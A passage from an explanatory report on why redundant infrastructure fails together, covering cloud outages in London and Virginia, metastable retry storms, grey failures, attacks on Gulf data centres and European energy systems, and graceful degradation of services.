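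which is 0.11% of the time, or about 9.5 hours a year. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, the shared failures. A third site exposed to the same shared causes would only reduce the 9.5 hours to 8.8, whereas halving the shared fraction would reduce them to 5.2. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the two sites are down together for twice as long as independence would predict.

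Customers can look for evidence of *β* in past failures of redundant systems, since contracts don't state it. The London outage of October 2026 is an unusually well-documented example.

### London, 20 October 2026

The final version of Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) explains that the data centre that failed had plenty of spare equipment. Two separate feeds, A and B, brought power from the grid, and staff could switch to a third supply by hand. Batteries could run the site for about five minutes while diesel generators started. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were responsible for starting the generators.

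A routine generator test on 14 October revealed problems that needed repair. Staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B to work on it safely, which left feed A carrying the whole site. At 06:53 on 20 October, an underground cable outside the building failed and feed A went dead.

The generators failed to start because the voltage sensor for feed B was on the grid side of the open breaker, where the line was still live. The controllers' software checked for voltage without checking whether the breaker was closed, so it registered a healthy supply and never sent the start command. The standby controller ran the same software and used the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. Staff then tried to move the load remotely, but the controllers blocked this because of the voltage reading. The batteries ran out while staff were switching to the third supply by hand.

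| Time in London | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | Feed A fails and the batteries take over |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out and the zone goes down |
| 07:09 | Traffic starts moving to the region's other two zones |
| 07:54 | The standby grid supply comes on |
| 08:20 | The data halls have power again |
| 08:50 | Storage devices begin recovering from the abrupt shutdown |
| 11:13 | Enough storage is ready for engineers to prepare for traffic |
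| 11:45 | Engineers start letting traffic back in gradually |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual machines are working |

The flaw mattered only when one feed was live but disconnected, a state that the repair created. If feed B had been connected, it would have carried the load. In a regional blackout, the flaw would probably have been harmless too, because feed B would have lost its voltage and the generators would have started. *Google Cloud*, the German trade account, concludes that duplicated parts can fail to provide backup if they run identical control logic.

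The halls were without power for 80 minutes, but the service outage lasted more than six hours. Many storage devices had stopped without shutting down properly, so engineers delayed restarting the services that relied on them to avoid losing data. A firm that planned for its fallback to last only as long as the power cut would have needed it for over four times that long.

Published durations differ because they measure different things. Google Cloud's notices that morning put the start at 07:08, while the later reports put it at 07:00. The first report gave a duration of 6 hours 10 minutes, and the final one gives 6 hours 8 minutes. Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs customers' programs across many machines, took 7 hours 34 minutes to recover fully, and a few databases did not come back until about 19:00.

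### How the trouble reached the other zones

The other two zones never lost power, and some services used them as intended. Copies of the Bigtable database in healthy zones took over, and Dataflow, which processes large batches of data, sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. But customers in the healthy zones also had errors.

Work redirected from the failed zone filled the spare capacity in the surviving zones, and some customers who tried to start replacement machines couldn't get any. With three equal sites, each must run below two-thirds of its capacity for two to absorb the load of the third, and Google hasn't published whether these zones did. The zones also depended on one another, so control software in the healthy zones kept calling components in the failed one and waiting for responses that never came.

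Apigee X, which manages the interfaces between firms' programs, keeps three copies of its data and needs two of them to agree. Each copy should be in a different zone, but a scheduling error had put two in the zone that failed, and some customers had errors for more than seven hours. If each zone were independently down 0.1% of the time, a service with one copy in each zone would have fewer than two copies available for under two minutes a year. With two of the three copies in one zone, that would rise to almost nine hours.

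AlloyDB, another database, took up to 95 minutes to begin some automatic switchovers to backups because notification of the failure arrived late.

Hosted AI services were also affected, but Google gave no figures for failed AI requests, so it is unclear how badly. Google's report of 27 October listed Vertex AI Prediction, which runs trained models for customers, among the products with problems outside the failed zone. The final version of the report lists a speech recognition service and a chatbot service among the affected products.

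### Which services stopped

The digital bank Revolut seems to have suffered most. Ingham's *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (2026) reports that it had trouble with card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, share trading and sign-ins. BNN Bloomberg's *Google Cloud outage hits U.K. banks* (2026) also lists Lloyds, Halifax and HSBC. Lloyds customers could log in to the app, but some had trouble with other online services.

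The evidence for logistics is weaker. KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks* reports complaints on Downdetector about the parcel company DPD, Royal Mail, the property site Rightmove and NHS England. Royal Mail said that letters and parcels were still arriving normally, while DPD did not immediately comment. The courts' video system also had problems, but Ingham could not establish whether Google was the cause.

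The outage shows that a fault in one building can interrupt payments at a bank. None of these accounts attributes a stopped payment or parcel to the loss of an AI model, and the failure of ordinary databases and servers is enough to explain what happened. British regulators were already worried about this kind of concentration, and in July 2026 they had placed Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle under direct oversight as critical suppliers to finance.

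Google has since corrected the controllers and planned checks of similar sites around the world. Staff at the London site now practise the emergency procedure twice a shift, including starting the generators by hand before the batteries run out.

### Other shared causes

Several redundant cooling systems had already failed at once in another of the London region's zones on 19 July 2022, the day Britain first recorded 40°C, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022). A heatwave strains the main cooling system and its backup at the same time.

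Small physical faults can also have wide or long-lasting effects. Google Cloud (2023) traced a failure of its Paris control plane to a water leak. The leak also made some pages of its management console unavailable worldwide. In July, Google Cloud (2026) reported that a three-millisecond voltage drop in the Netherlands had led to a cooling failure and an outage of almost 15 hours. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes an intermittent outage in March at a company that rents out computers for AI. The company's power supplier had planned one interruption for maintenance, but several unannounced ones followed over the next few hours.

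Placing backup sites far apart offers little protection against a fault in software they share. In June 2025, a fault in a new feature disrupted Google Cloud and many of the services that relied on it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* quotes Google's admission that the feature lacked proper error handling and had no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers introduce a change gradually. *Incident Review*, from GitLab, a Google Cloud customer that stores programmers' code, notes that spreading work over several zones doesn't help when the provider's fault is global. In February 2026, a clean-up job at the network company Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address range on a list. Haranas reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 of them before engineers stopped it. Several sites can also fail together in a war, as Amazon's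 did in the Gulf in March 2026.

These cases show that shared failures are a real problem, but they can't be used to estimate *β* because companies write long reports about backups that fail and seldom publish anything about those that work.

### Virginia, October 2025

Redundancy helped cause the AWS outage of October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a list of numerical addresses. One program regularly draws up a new plan for these records. Three copies of a second program, each in a different zone, apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one copy fails.

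Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. The first copy was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old plan.
2. The second copy applied a much newer plan and then started deleting old ones.
3. The first copy had checked at the start that its plan was the newest. That was no longer true, but it overwrote the newer plan anyway.
4. The second copy's clean-up deleted the old plan that was now in use, which left the database's main address record empty.

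The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Until they did, customers and Amazon's own systems in the region couldn't open new connections to the database, even though the database itself had not broken down.

Engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. Most of the remaining time went on starting new servers. Amazon's control software holds a lease on each physical machine and can't start a new server on a machine whose lease has lapsed. Renewing a lease required the DynamoDB database, so many lapsed during the fault. When the database returned, the software tried to renew them all at once, and each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this a "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it.

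At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the control machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28. The system that distributes network settings then had a backlog, so some new servers started without a working connection. Health checks on these servers alternately failed and passed, so load balancers took working equipment out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36.

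Connected control did harm here because it relied on wrong information. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a service that didn't need DynamoDB or new machines could have kept running. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates between regions lagged.

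The effects also reached beyond Amazon's Virginia region. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. A defect in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, made it look up some users' permissions in Virginia, so those users couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half. InfoQ (2025) reports that engineers afterward debated using several regions or leaving the public cloud.

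The outage also disrupted call centres, a common fallback when chatbots fail. Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, had errors for much of the night and morning. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. A bank that ran both its chatbot and its Connect call centre in that region could have lost both at once.

### Why repairing the fault may not end the outage

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named overloads of this kind. In a metastable failure, a brief shock pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reaction keeps it there after the shock has passed. The most common reaction is a retry storm, in which programs that get no answer keep resending their requests.

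Suppose a service receives 800 requests a second and can handle 1,000. Customers' software waits five seconds for an answer and retries up to three times. A short fault lets a long queue build up, and every answer then takes more than five seconds. Each request produces four attempts, so the service faces

800 × 4 = 3,200 attempts a second.

Engineers repair the fault and restore the full capacity of 1,000, but the queue stays full because the servers spend their time on attempts that customers' software has already abandoned. No answer arrives in time, so the retries continue. Doubling the capacity to 2,000 wouldn't clear the queue. Until the queue is short again, the service has to admit fewer than 250 new requests a second to bring attempts below 1,000. That means turning away more than two-thirds of its customers, although it can normally serve them all with capacity to spare. Valdez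 and colleagues describe this hysteresis in networks whose nodes can recover.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Each request times out after five seconds and can be retried up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. With room for 150 requests in its queue, the server still has not recovered half an hour later, though it can handle twice the normal load. With room for 35, it recovers. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every answer comes too late. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, within the timeout.

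*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) searched hundreds of incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. It attributes at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases, and engineers recovered from a similar share by cutting the load directly. These shares are rough because some of the reports were vague and the researchers had to use their judgement.

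Huang and colleagues also explain why companies run systems that can get stuck. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of them. This is much cheaper than buying ten databases, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems. The mechanism is more credible because it has turned up in so many fields.

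In the November 2026 Microsoft outage, servers that came back online failed again under the waiting traffic. In London, Google let traffic back in gradually, which probably helped it avoid a second collapse.

### Why slow and costly answers make it worse

Hosted AI is probably more prone to retry storms than an ordinary database. An abandoned database lookup might waste a hundredth of a second of computer time, while an abandoned answer from a large model can waste many seconds on an expensive processor. Some of the timeouts at Microsoft wasted work this way.

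The processors are expensive, which also discourages owners from keeping spare capacity. The service in the example runs at 80% of its capacity and can absorb a 25% surge in traffic. If its owner saved money by running it at 95%, a surge of just over 5% would overload it.

Requests to a language model also vary greatly in size. Huang and colleagues measure capacity in units of work instead of requests, so a system that can do 100 units a second can serve 100 requests of one unit each or 50 of two units each. If customers of the service in the example began asking for answers that took 30% more work, its load would rise from 800 units to 1,040 and exceed its capacity, even with the same number of requests and every machine working.

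AI agents can multiply the attempts further, because they often reach a model through several layers of software. If an agent tries each request up to four times, and the gateway it uses tries each of those up to four times, one request can become 16 attempts. The 800 requests a second could become 12,800 attempts.

Providers can limit the waste by stopping the computation as soon as the customer's software stops waiting for a response, and they can tell that software to wait longer between retries. It is unclear how many do so consistently. Isaacs and colleagues cite an outage at OpenAI as a recent metastable failure, but the outage doesn't establish that inference was the part that got stuck. The argument that AI makes such failures worse therefore rests mostly on how the technology works, and less on recorded incidents.

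### When the monitors show no problem

A backup helps only if something detects that the main service has failed. In a grey failure, monitoring shows a healthy service while users get errors. The London controllers had a similar problem, because their sensor showed live voltage while no grid power was reaching the halls.

Missed failures cost as much as shared ones. Take two sites that are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, and suppose that monitoring misses a tenth of the main site's downtime. During that tenth, the backup stands idle while customers have no service. They are without service for

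0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

of the time. That is again 0.11%, the same as when a tenth of failures hit both sites.

During the Virginia outage, AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account details then began returning invalid responses. Engineers had designed the support centre to bypass that system only if it failed to respond, so the support centre accepted the invalid responses and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours, when many of them needed help.

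Other grey failures affect only some functions. During an incident in the western United States in August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) reported that reading and writing data worked normally while some requests to create machines or storage remained stuck. A monitor that tested only reading and writing would have missed the problem. Treating healthy equipment as faulty also does damage, as in Virginia, where failed checks took working equipment out of service.

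A firm that uses hosted AI can run the same kind of test as a control room that simulates a line failure. The delivery firm could send the model a small routing problem every few minutes and check the answer against a known good route. Instead of relying on the provider's average, it could also track how many of its own requests get a usable reply.

### Clouds compared with a firm's own servers

Defenders of the cloud reply that most firms would do worse on their own. Few could afford two grid feeds, a third supply and a bank of generators, or engineers on duty around the clock. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, write that safeguards prevent or soften "the vast majority of failures" in public clouds, but they give no figure.

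The outages partly support the reply. The London outage lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, or 0.07% of a year. A firm whose own server room worked 99.9% of the time would lose 8.8 hours a year, more than the London zone lost that day. The Virginia event lasted 0.17% of a year, but many customers' servers kept working throughout. If AWS had 15 major outages in a decade, as Huang and colleagues count, it averaged one every eight months across all its regions, and a single customer would have been affected by only some of them.

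It is plausible that clouds are more reliable than most firms' own servers, particularly for small firms, but the public data can't confirm it. A fair comparison would need the failure rates of firms' own servers, which companies rarely publish. AWS has committed to explaining its major failures in public, whereas a wholesaler whose server room floods has no reason to tell anyone. Surveys often measure something else, such as the cost of outages. Haranas cites a 2026 Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, but this doesn't show whether clouds or private sites fail more often.

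Even if moving to the cloud makes each firm more reliable, customers can be worse off if the firms fail together. Suppose two banks run their own servers, and each is down for ten hours a year at unrelated times. A customer with a card from each bank would be unable to pay with either card for about 41 seconds a year on average. If both banks moved to the same cloud zone and were down for only six hours a year, but always together, the customer would be unable to pay for six hours.

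Private servers can also fail at the same time from a shared cause. Ingham recalls the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike two years earlier, which crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airports and the NHS. Leaving the cloud would not have protected a firm that ran the same software on its own machines.

A fairly unreliable backup can therefore still be useful if it fails at different times from the main service. Suppose the delivery firm's hosted model is down 0.5% of the time. If its backup were a second model in the same cloud that was also down 0.5% of the time and shared a tenth of the first one's failures, the firm would have neither model for about 4.6 hours a year. An old route planner on a computer at the depot might be down 5% of the time, but if its failures were unrelated to the cloud's, the firm would have neither the planner nor the hosted model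 for only about 2.2 hours a year. Its routes would be worse whenever it had to use the planner.

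## Whether a deliberate attack changes the outcome

An attacker can make a service's main site and its backup fail together, so people who plan for attacks treat them as a different problem from accidents. Engineers who plan for accidents reply that a data centre without power is in the same position whether a digger or a drone cut the cable. The two groups disagree partly because the first is thinking about the initial damage, which the attacker's choice of target affects, while the engineers are mostly thinking about the hours that follow.

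### What an attacker can do that an accident can't

A deliberate attack can do more damage than an accident because an attacker can choose the component that most others share. Suppose a country runs its online services from 100 buildings, and one of them hosts 30% of the services while the other 99 split the rest equally. If one building fails at random, the average loss is 1% of the services, the same as if all the buildings were the same size. But an attacker who knows which building is the largest can remove 30%. The substations that many internet exchange buildings share on Shreedhar and colleagues' map would be similar targets.

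An attacker can also hit several sites on the same day. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that disables both of a firm's sites for 30 days. On average that adds

0.01 × 720 = 7.2 hours

a year without either site. In the earlier example of two sites that share a tenth of their failures, accidents cost 9.5 hours. Better maintenance would reduce the 9.5 hours but not the 7.2. The average is also a poor description of what the firm would experience, which is most likely decades of nothing and then a month without service.

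Recovery is different too if the attacker comes back. Suppose a repair takes a time *R* without interruptions, attacks arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and each one destroys the work done so far. The expected time to finish is then

(e^(*λR*) − 1)/*λ*.

Repeated attacks can delay slow repairs much more than quick ones. With an attack every ten days on average, a four-hour repair takes about two minutes longer than usual, while a 20-day repair takes 64 days.

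Finally, an attacker may leave behind data and equipment that nobody can trust. Engineers can restart whatever still works after a power cut, but after an intrusion they may have to check it first, which prolongs the outage. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, advises operators to plan on the assumption that their control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", which few accident plans do.

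### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, objects hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 AWS services in the region went down and that Amazon did not at first confirm an attack. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that by 3 March Amazon had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near another site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there.

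Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report of the first known disruption of a big American technology company's data centre by military action.

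The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. As in London, the loss of ordinary servers and databases is enough to explain these disruptions. The American military also uses AWS to run an unclassified version of the AI model Claude, according to the same article. AWS has data centres in many countries, so the Gulf data centres may not have been involved. But a cloud company that serves both an army and a bank may attract attacks that also disable the bank, and the bank would not find this risk by testing its own systems.

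#### Did the zones fail together?

Two of the Emirates region's three availability zones failed on the first day. By September, AWS was listing resources in all three as affected, according to a copy of its notice on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*. A service that keeps one copy of its data in each zone and needs two copies to agree would have stopped, even if engineers had placed the copies perfectly. If zones failed independently, as in the earlier example, such a service would be down for about a minute and a half a year, so a one-day outage equals more than 900 years of expected downtime.

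Customers then had to decide where to move their services. On 2 March, AWS advised those in Bahrain to start replacement resources in one of the undamaged zones there or in another region, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The software company Kong began moving its affected services to Bahrain's two healthy zones that day, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Red Hat, another software company, told its customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

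Bahrain was within reach of the same drones, so it was not the sensible choice that a neighbouring region would have been after an ordinary fire. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports a second disruption there later in March, although AWS did not confirm whether drones had damaged its buildings directly. The database company MongoDB later warned that customers' work in Bahrain had stopped and that they could not move it to another region or restore it from backups there. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) reports that work in the Emirates was badly impaired but had not stopped entirely. This is the best evidence in the Gulf case that the cause of the damage affects the recovery, because customers who knew that the fire came from a war had a reason to avoid the nearest backup.

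#### Months instead of hours

The end of the outage is hard to date. Pingoru lists one AWS incident as resolved on 21 April, after almost 50 days. MongoDB marked its notice as resolved on 3 September, but said that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy its status page.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three Emirates zones. It was still trying to recover resources in the other two. Haranas describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline, with damage in several zones. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that AWS could not restart several sites. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports permanent data loss in both countries. AWS promised an update on restoring its services "in the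 coming months".

Most customers did not have to wait for the buildings to be rebuilt. AWS says they resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Customers whose only copy was in the lost zone could do neither. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* cites this as evidence that spreading work over zones in one region has limits. An earthquake could expose the same limits, so physical destruction explains the long outage better than hostile intent does. Intent helps explain why the damage hit several Amazon sites within days, and why a rebuilt site might be attacked again.

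Customers who rent AI models may find it harder to move than those who rent ordinary servers. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce inference capacity is. He was arguing for more data centres, but if he is right, a firm that copied all its data abroad could still struggle to find processors there to run its model.

### Switching Ukraine back on by hand

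In the Gulf, the attackers destroyed equipment. Attacks on computers can leave the power lines and machinery intact, and people may then be able to operate them directly.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. CISA, whose team interviewed the companies' staff, says the attacks affected about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American programme on the security of industrial equipment, counts more than 50 affected substations. Field crews operated the system by hand and restored power in less than four hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

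Restoring a grid this way depends on having enough crews. If each substation took a crew an hour, including the drive, 17 crews could switch 50 substations back on in three hours. Five crews would need ten hours. A utility that had cut its field staff after automating its substations would therefore take longer to recover from the same attack, or from a software fault that opened the same switches.

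*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, rated the attack's effect on the power system as low. Only a small share of Ukraine's consumers lost power, and only briefly. The report also noted that the affected power companies would probably rate the incident as high or critical.

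CISA's team concluded that the intruders had tried to hinder the recovery by damaging equipment, and two months later all three companies were still operating under constraints. An accident that erased control computers could also constrain operations for that long, but it would be less likely to hit three companies within the same half-hour or to include damage aimed at the repair.

### Wind turbines that kept turning

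The attack on Viasat's satellite internet service on 24 February 2022 spread much further and interrupted much less electricity. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that tens of thousands of modems across Europe lost their connection, including most of those active in Ukraine. The German manufacturer Enercon could no longer remotely monitor or control 5,800 of its wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022).

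The turbines kept generating in automatic mode. Grid operators could still reduce their output through a separate connection, according to an Enercon statement carried by the trade site Evwind. But Enercon could no longer reset a turbine remotely after a fault and had to send a service team to the site.

Sending a team to reset a turbine becomes a large problem when thousands of turbines need it. Suppose, for illustration, that each turbine needs a reset once a month. The 5,800 turbines would then need about 193 visits a day, and if a team could manage four, Enercon would need nearly 50 teams. With only 25, more turbines would stand idle every day, even though the attack had not stopped any of them. The backlog would grow in the same way if a faulty update had disabled the modems.

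Viasat largely stabilised its network within hours and fully within several days, but many customers needed new modems. By 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 to its distributors. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April, 54 days after the attack. Many wind farms had no second communication link, so Enercon began preparing mobile-network backups for them.

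Enercon wasn't the target, and it called the loss of contact with its turbines collateral damage. The turbines were affected because they shared a supplier with the attacker's enemy, much as customers of the Gulf data centres did, and not because the attacker was skilled at choosing targets.

### Poland in the cold

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept producing electricity. Generators did the same in the better designs in Korkali and colleagues' simulation, although in Poland a real attacker had cut the signal.

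The farms can run safely without a signal only while the grid doesn't need them to change what they are doing. In Spain, more plants needed to adjust as the voltage rose. CERT Polska warns that the attackers' level of access created a risk of generation stopping, but adds that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid in the conditions at the time.

The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt, and the heat stayed on. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister as saying that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska's analysis doesn't support that claim for the attacks on the wind and solar farms. The minister's figure matches the number of customers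 served by the heat plant, where the danger of losing heat may well have been greater.

At another heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, the steam turbine and water treatment system shut down at about 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff started recovering the plant at about 7:30, and no customers lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that it took more than three months to work out what had happened.

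The staff responded to the attack as if it were an accident and got the plant running again quickly, which makes this a nearly ideal test of whether the cause matters. But their response left the plant exposed, because the intruder remained in its network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began, and could perhaps have shut it down again. The recovery work also erased records that would have helped investigators.

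### Breadth, duration and manual operation

The table compares the attacks by how much they affected, how long the effects lasted, and whether people or local equipment could carry on.

| Attack | Breadth | Duration | Operation without the lost system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 customers of three companies | Power back in under 4 hours, control still constrained after two months | Yes, by crews at substations |
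| Viasat, 2022 (Enercon's turbines) | 5,800 turbines, 11 gigawatts | Over 95% reconnected after 54 days | Yes, automatically, with visits to clear faults |
| Poland, 2025 (wind and solar) | At least 30 farms | Generation continued throughout | Yes, by local equipment |
| Poland, 2025 (smaller heat plant) | A plant serving 50,000 residents | Short shutdown, heat supply uninterrupted | Yes, after staff restored the controls |
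| Gulf, 2026 | At least three sites in two cloud regions | More than six months for some customers | Not at the destroyed sites, though most customers moved elsewhere |

How widely an attack spreads is a poor guide to the harm it does. Losing contact with 11 gigawatts of wind power caused less disruption than losing about 50 substations, because the turbines could generate without the link. The loss of control also lasted far longer than any loss of electricity. The Gulf case differs from the others because nobody can operate a burnt server by hand, so customers needed a second copy of the data and a second machine.

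Five cases can't settle whether a deliberate attack changes the outcome, particularly as investigators chose them for their novelty. The cases also differ in more than one way: the only attack that caused physical destruction on this scale was also the only one after which the attacker is known to have returned within weeks. None of these accounts attributes the damage to the loss of an AI model. The turbine and substation cases are a reasonable guide to AI that advises or adjusts equipment, while the data centre cases are a better guide to services that cannot work without their provider.

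### How far preparing for accidents helps

Accidents have caused more outages than these computer attacks, and the largest affected far more people. The North American blackout of 2003 affected about 50 million people, roughly 74 times as many as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, even if each Ukrainian customer was a household of three. Accidents also caused the Iberian blackout, the Virginia and London cloud outages, and Microsoft's lost day of email, so a firm that prepared only for attackers would have prepared for the rarer event.

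In wartime, when attacks keep damaging the grid, the number of people without power depends on how quickly engineers restore it. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026) reports that engineers restored power in April to nearly 4 million consumers whom Russian attacks and fighting had cut off, some of whom may have lost it more than once. That is about 133,000 a day. If each outage lasted half a day on average, about 67,000 consumers would have been without power at any moment. If each lasted three days, about 400,000 would have been.

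A record without incidents is also weaker evidence about attacks than about accidents, because attackers can adapt to defences, whereas preparing for one generator fault doesn't make a different one more likely. SANS and E-ISAC found that the attackers in Ukraine had adapted to each company's defences, and warned that the next attack might be deliberately different from the last.

Even so, most of the useful preparations in these cases would have worked against an accident. Crews who can switch a substation by hand don't need to know who turned it off. The same is true of turbines that regulate themselves and of a second communication link. Where planning for attacks differs, it mostly means taking a familiar precaution further:

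- Backup sites need more distance between them. A second zone in the same region is usually enough for a fire in one building, but not for a war.
- Backup copies need more separation from the main system. An instant copy protects against a broken disk, but it also reproduces a deletion, whether a clumsy employee or an intruder made it. Older copies that the main system can't alter cover both.
- Spare equipment has to be sufficient for many simultaneous failures, as Viasat's customers found when they needed tens of thousands of modems.

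Operators usually want to restore remote control and automation as soon as possible after an accident, but reconnecting quickly after an intrusion may hand control back to the intruder. SANS and E-ISAC therefore recommend that utilities be able to pause commands from equipment they no longer trust and work by hand until they have checked it. This prolongs manual operation, so it requires more staff than if the same technical fault were accidental.

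An operator often doesn't know the cause at first, as happened at the smaller Polish plant. While investigating, the operator could keep essential equipment running locally and delay only the remote connections. This does little harm if the fault turns out to be a contractor's mistake, provided crews can manage without those connections for a few more hours.

The delivery firm's saved routes would be as useful after an attack on its AI provider as after a cable fault. But if an intruder might have altered the firm's own delivery records, the latest routes on the drivers' phones could also be wrong. The dispatchers would then have to start from an older copy and confirm the day's changes by phone, which would take longer than the three minutes per van they need when they can trust the data.

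## Whether services can step down instead of stopping

Saved routes, hand-operated switches and older copies of data let a service do part of its job while its normal systems are down. Engineers call this graceful degradation. Quality or volume falls in steps as conditions worsen, but the essential functions continue. Few people would argue for a sudden stop instead, and the dispute is mostly about what fallbacks cost and whether one that sits unused for years will work when needed.

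### Measuring a partial loss

In 2003 the earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a way to compare such failures. They plotted the quality of a service over time and measured the loss as the area between that curve and full service. If *Q*(*t*) is the share of normal service delivered at time *t*, the loss is

*L* = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*.

The unit is the service-hour, which is what customers lose when the whole service is down for an hour.

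A long partial outage can cause a greater loss of service than a short total one. Suppose service drops to 40% for four hours and then recovers linearly over the next six. The loss is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 service-hours during the first four hours and ½ × 0.6 × 6 = 1.8 during the recovery, for a total of 4.2. If service instead stops completely for three hours and then recovers immediately, the loss is 3.0.

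A hospital's managers might still prefer the partial outage. If they need 30% of their normal computing service to run emergency and intensive care, the partial outage never takes them below that level, while the total stop leaves them below it for three hours. A payment system has a similar minimum, because people can't put off some purchases, such as insulin.

The answer changes if the minimum is higher. A hospital that needed 50% would be below it for five hours in the partial outage, counting the first hour of the recovery, and for three hours in the total stop. The shortfall would be much shallower in the partial outage, though, with an area between the minimum and the curve of 0.45 service-hours, compared with 1.5 in the total stop. Managers who haven't worked out their minimum can't tell which of these failures to spend money on preventing.

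### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's outage began, American officials deliberately cut back a service that was still partly working. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, said in a statement that several of the centres that guide aircraft between airports had communication trouble. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Ryan (2026), in *Ground Stop Could Cost Airlines $345 Million*, reports that the agency halted departures nationwide from about 3:54 until 8:15. It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

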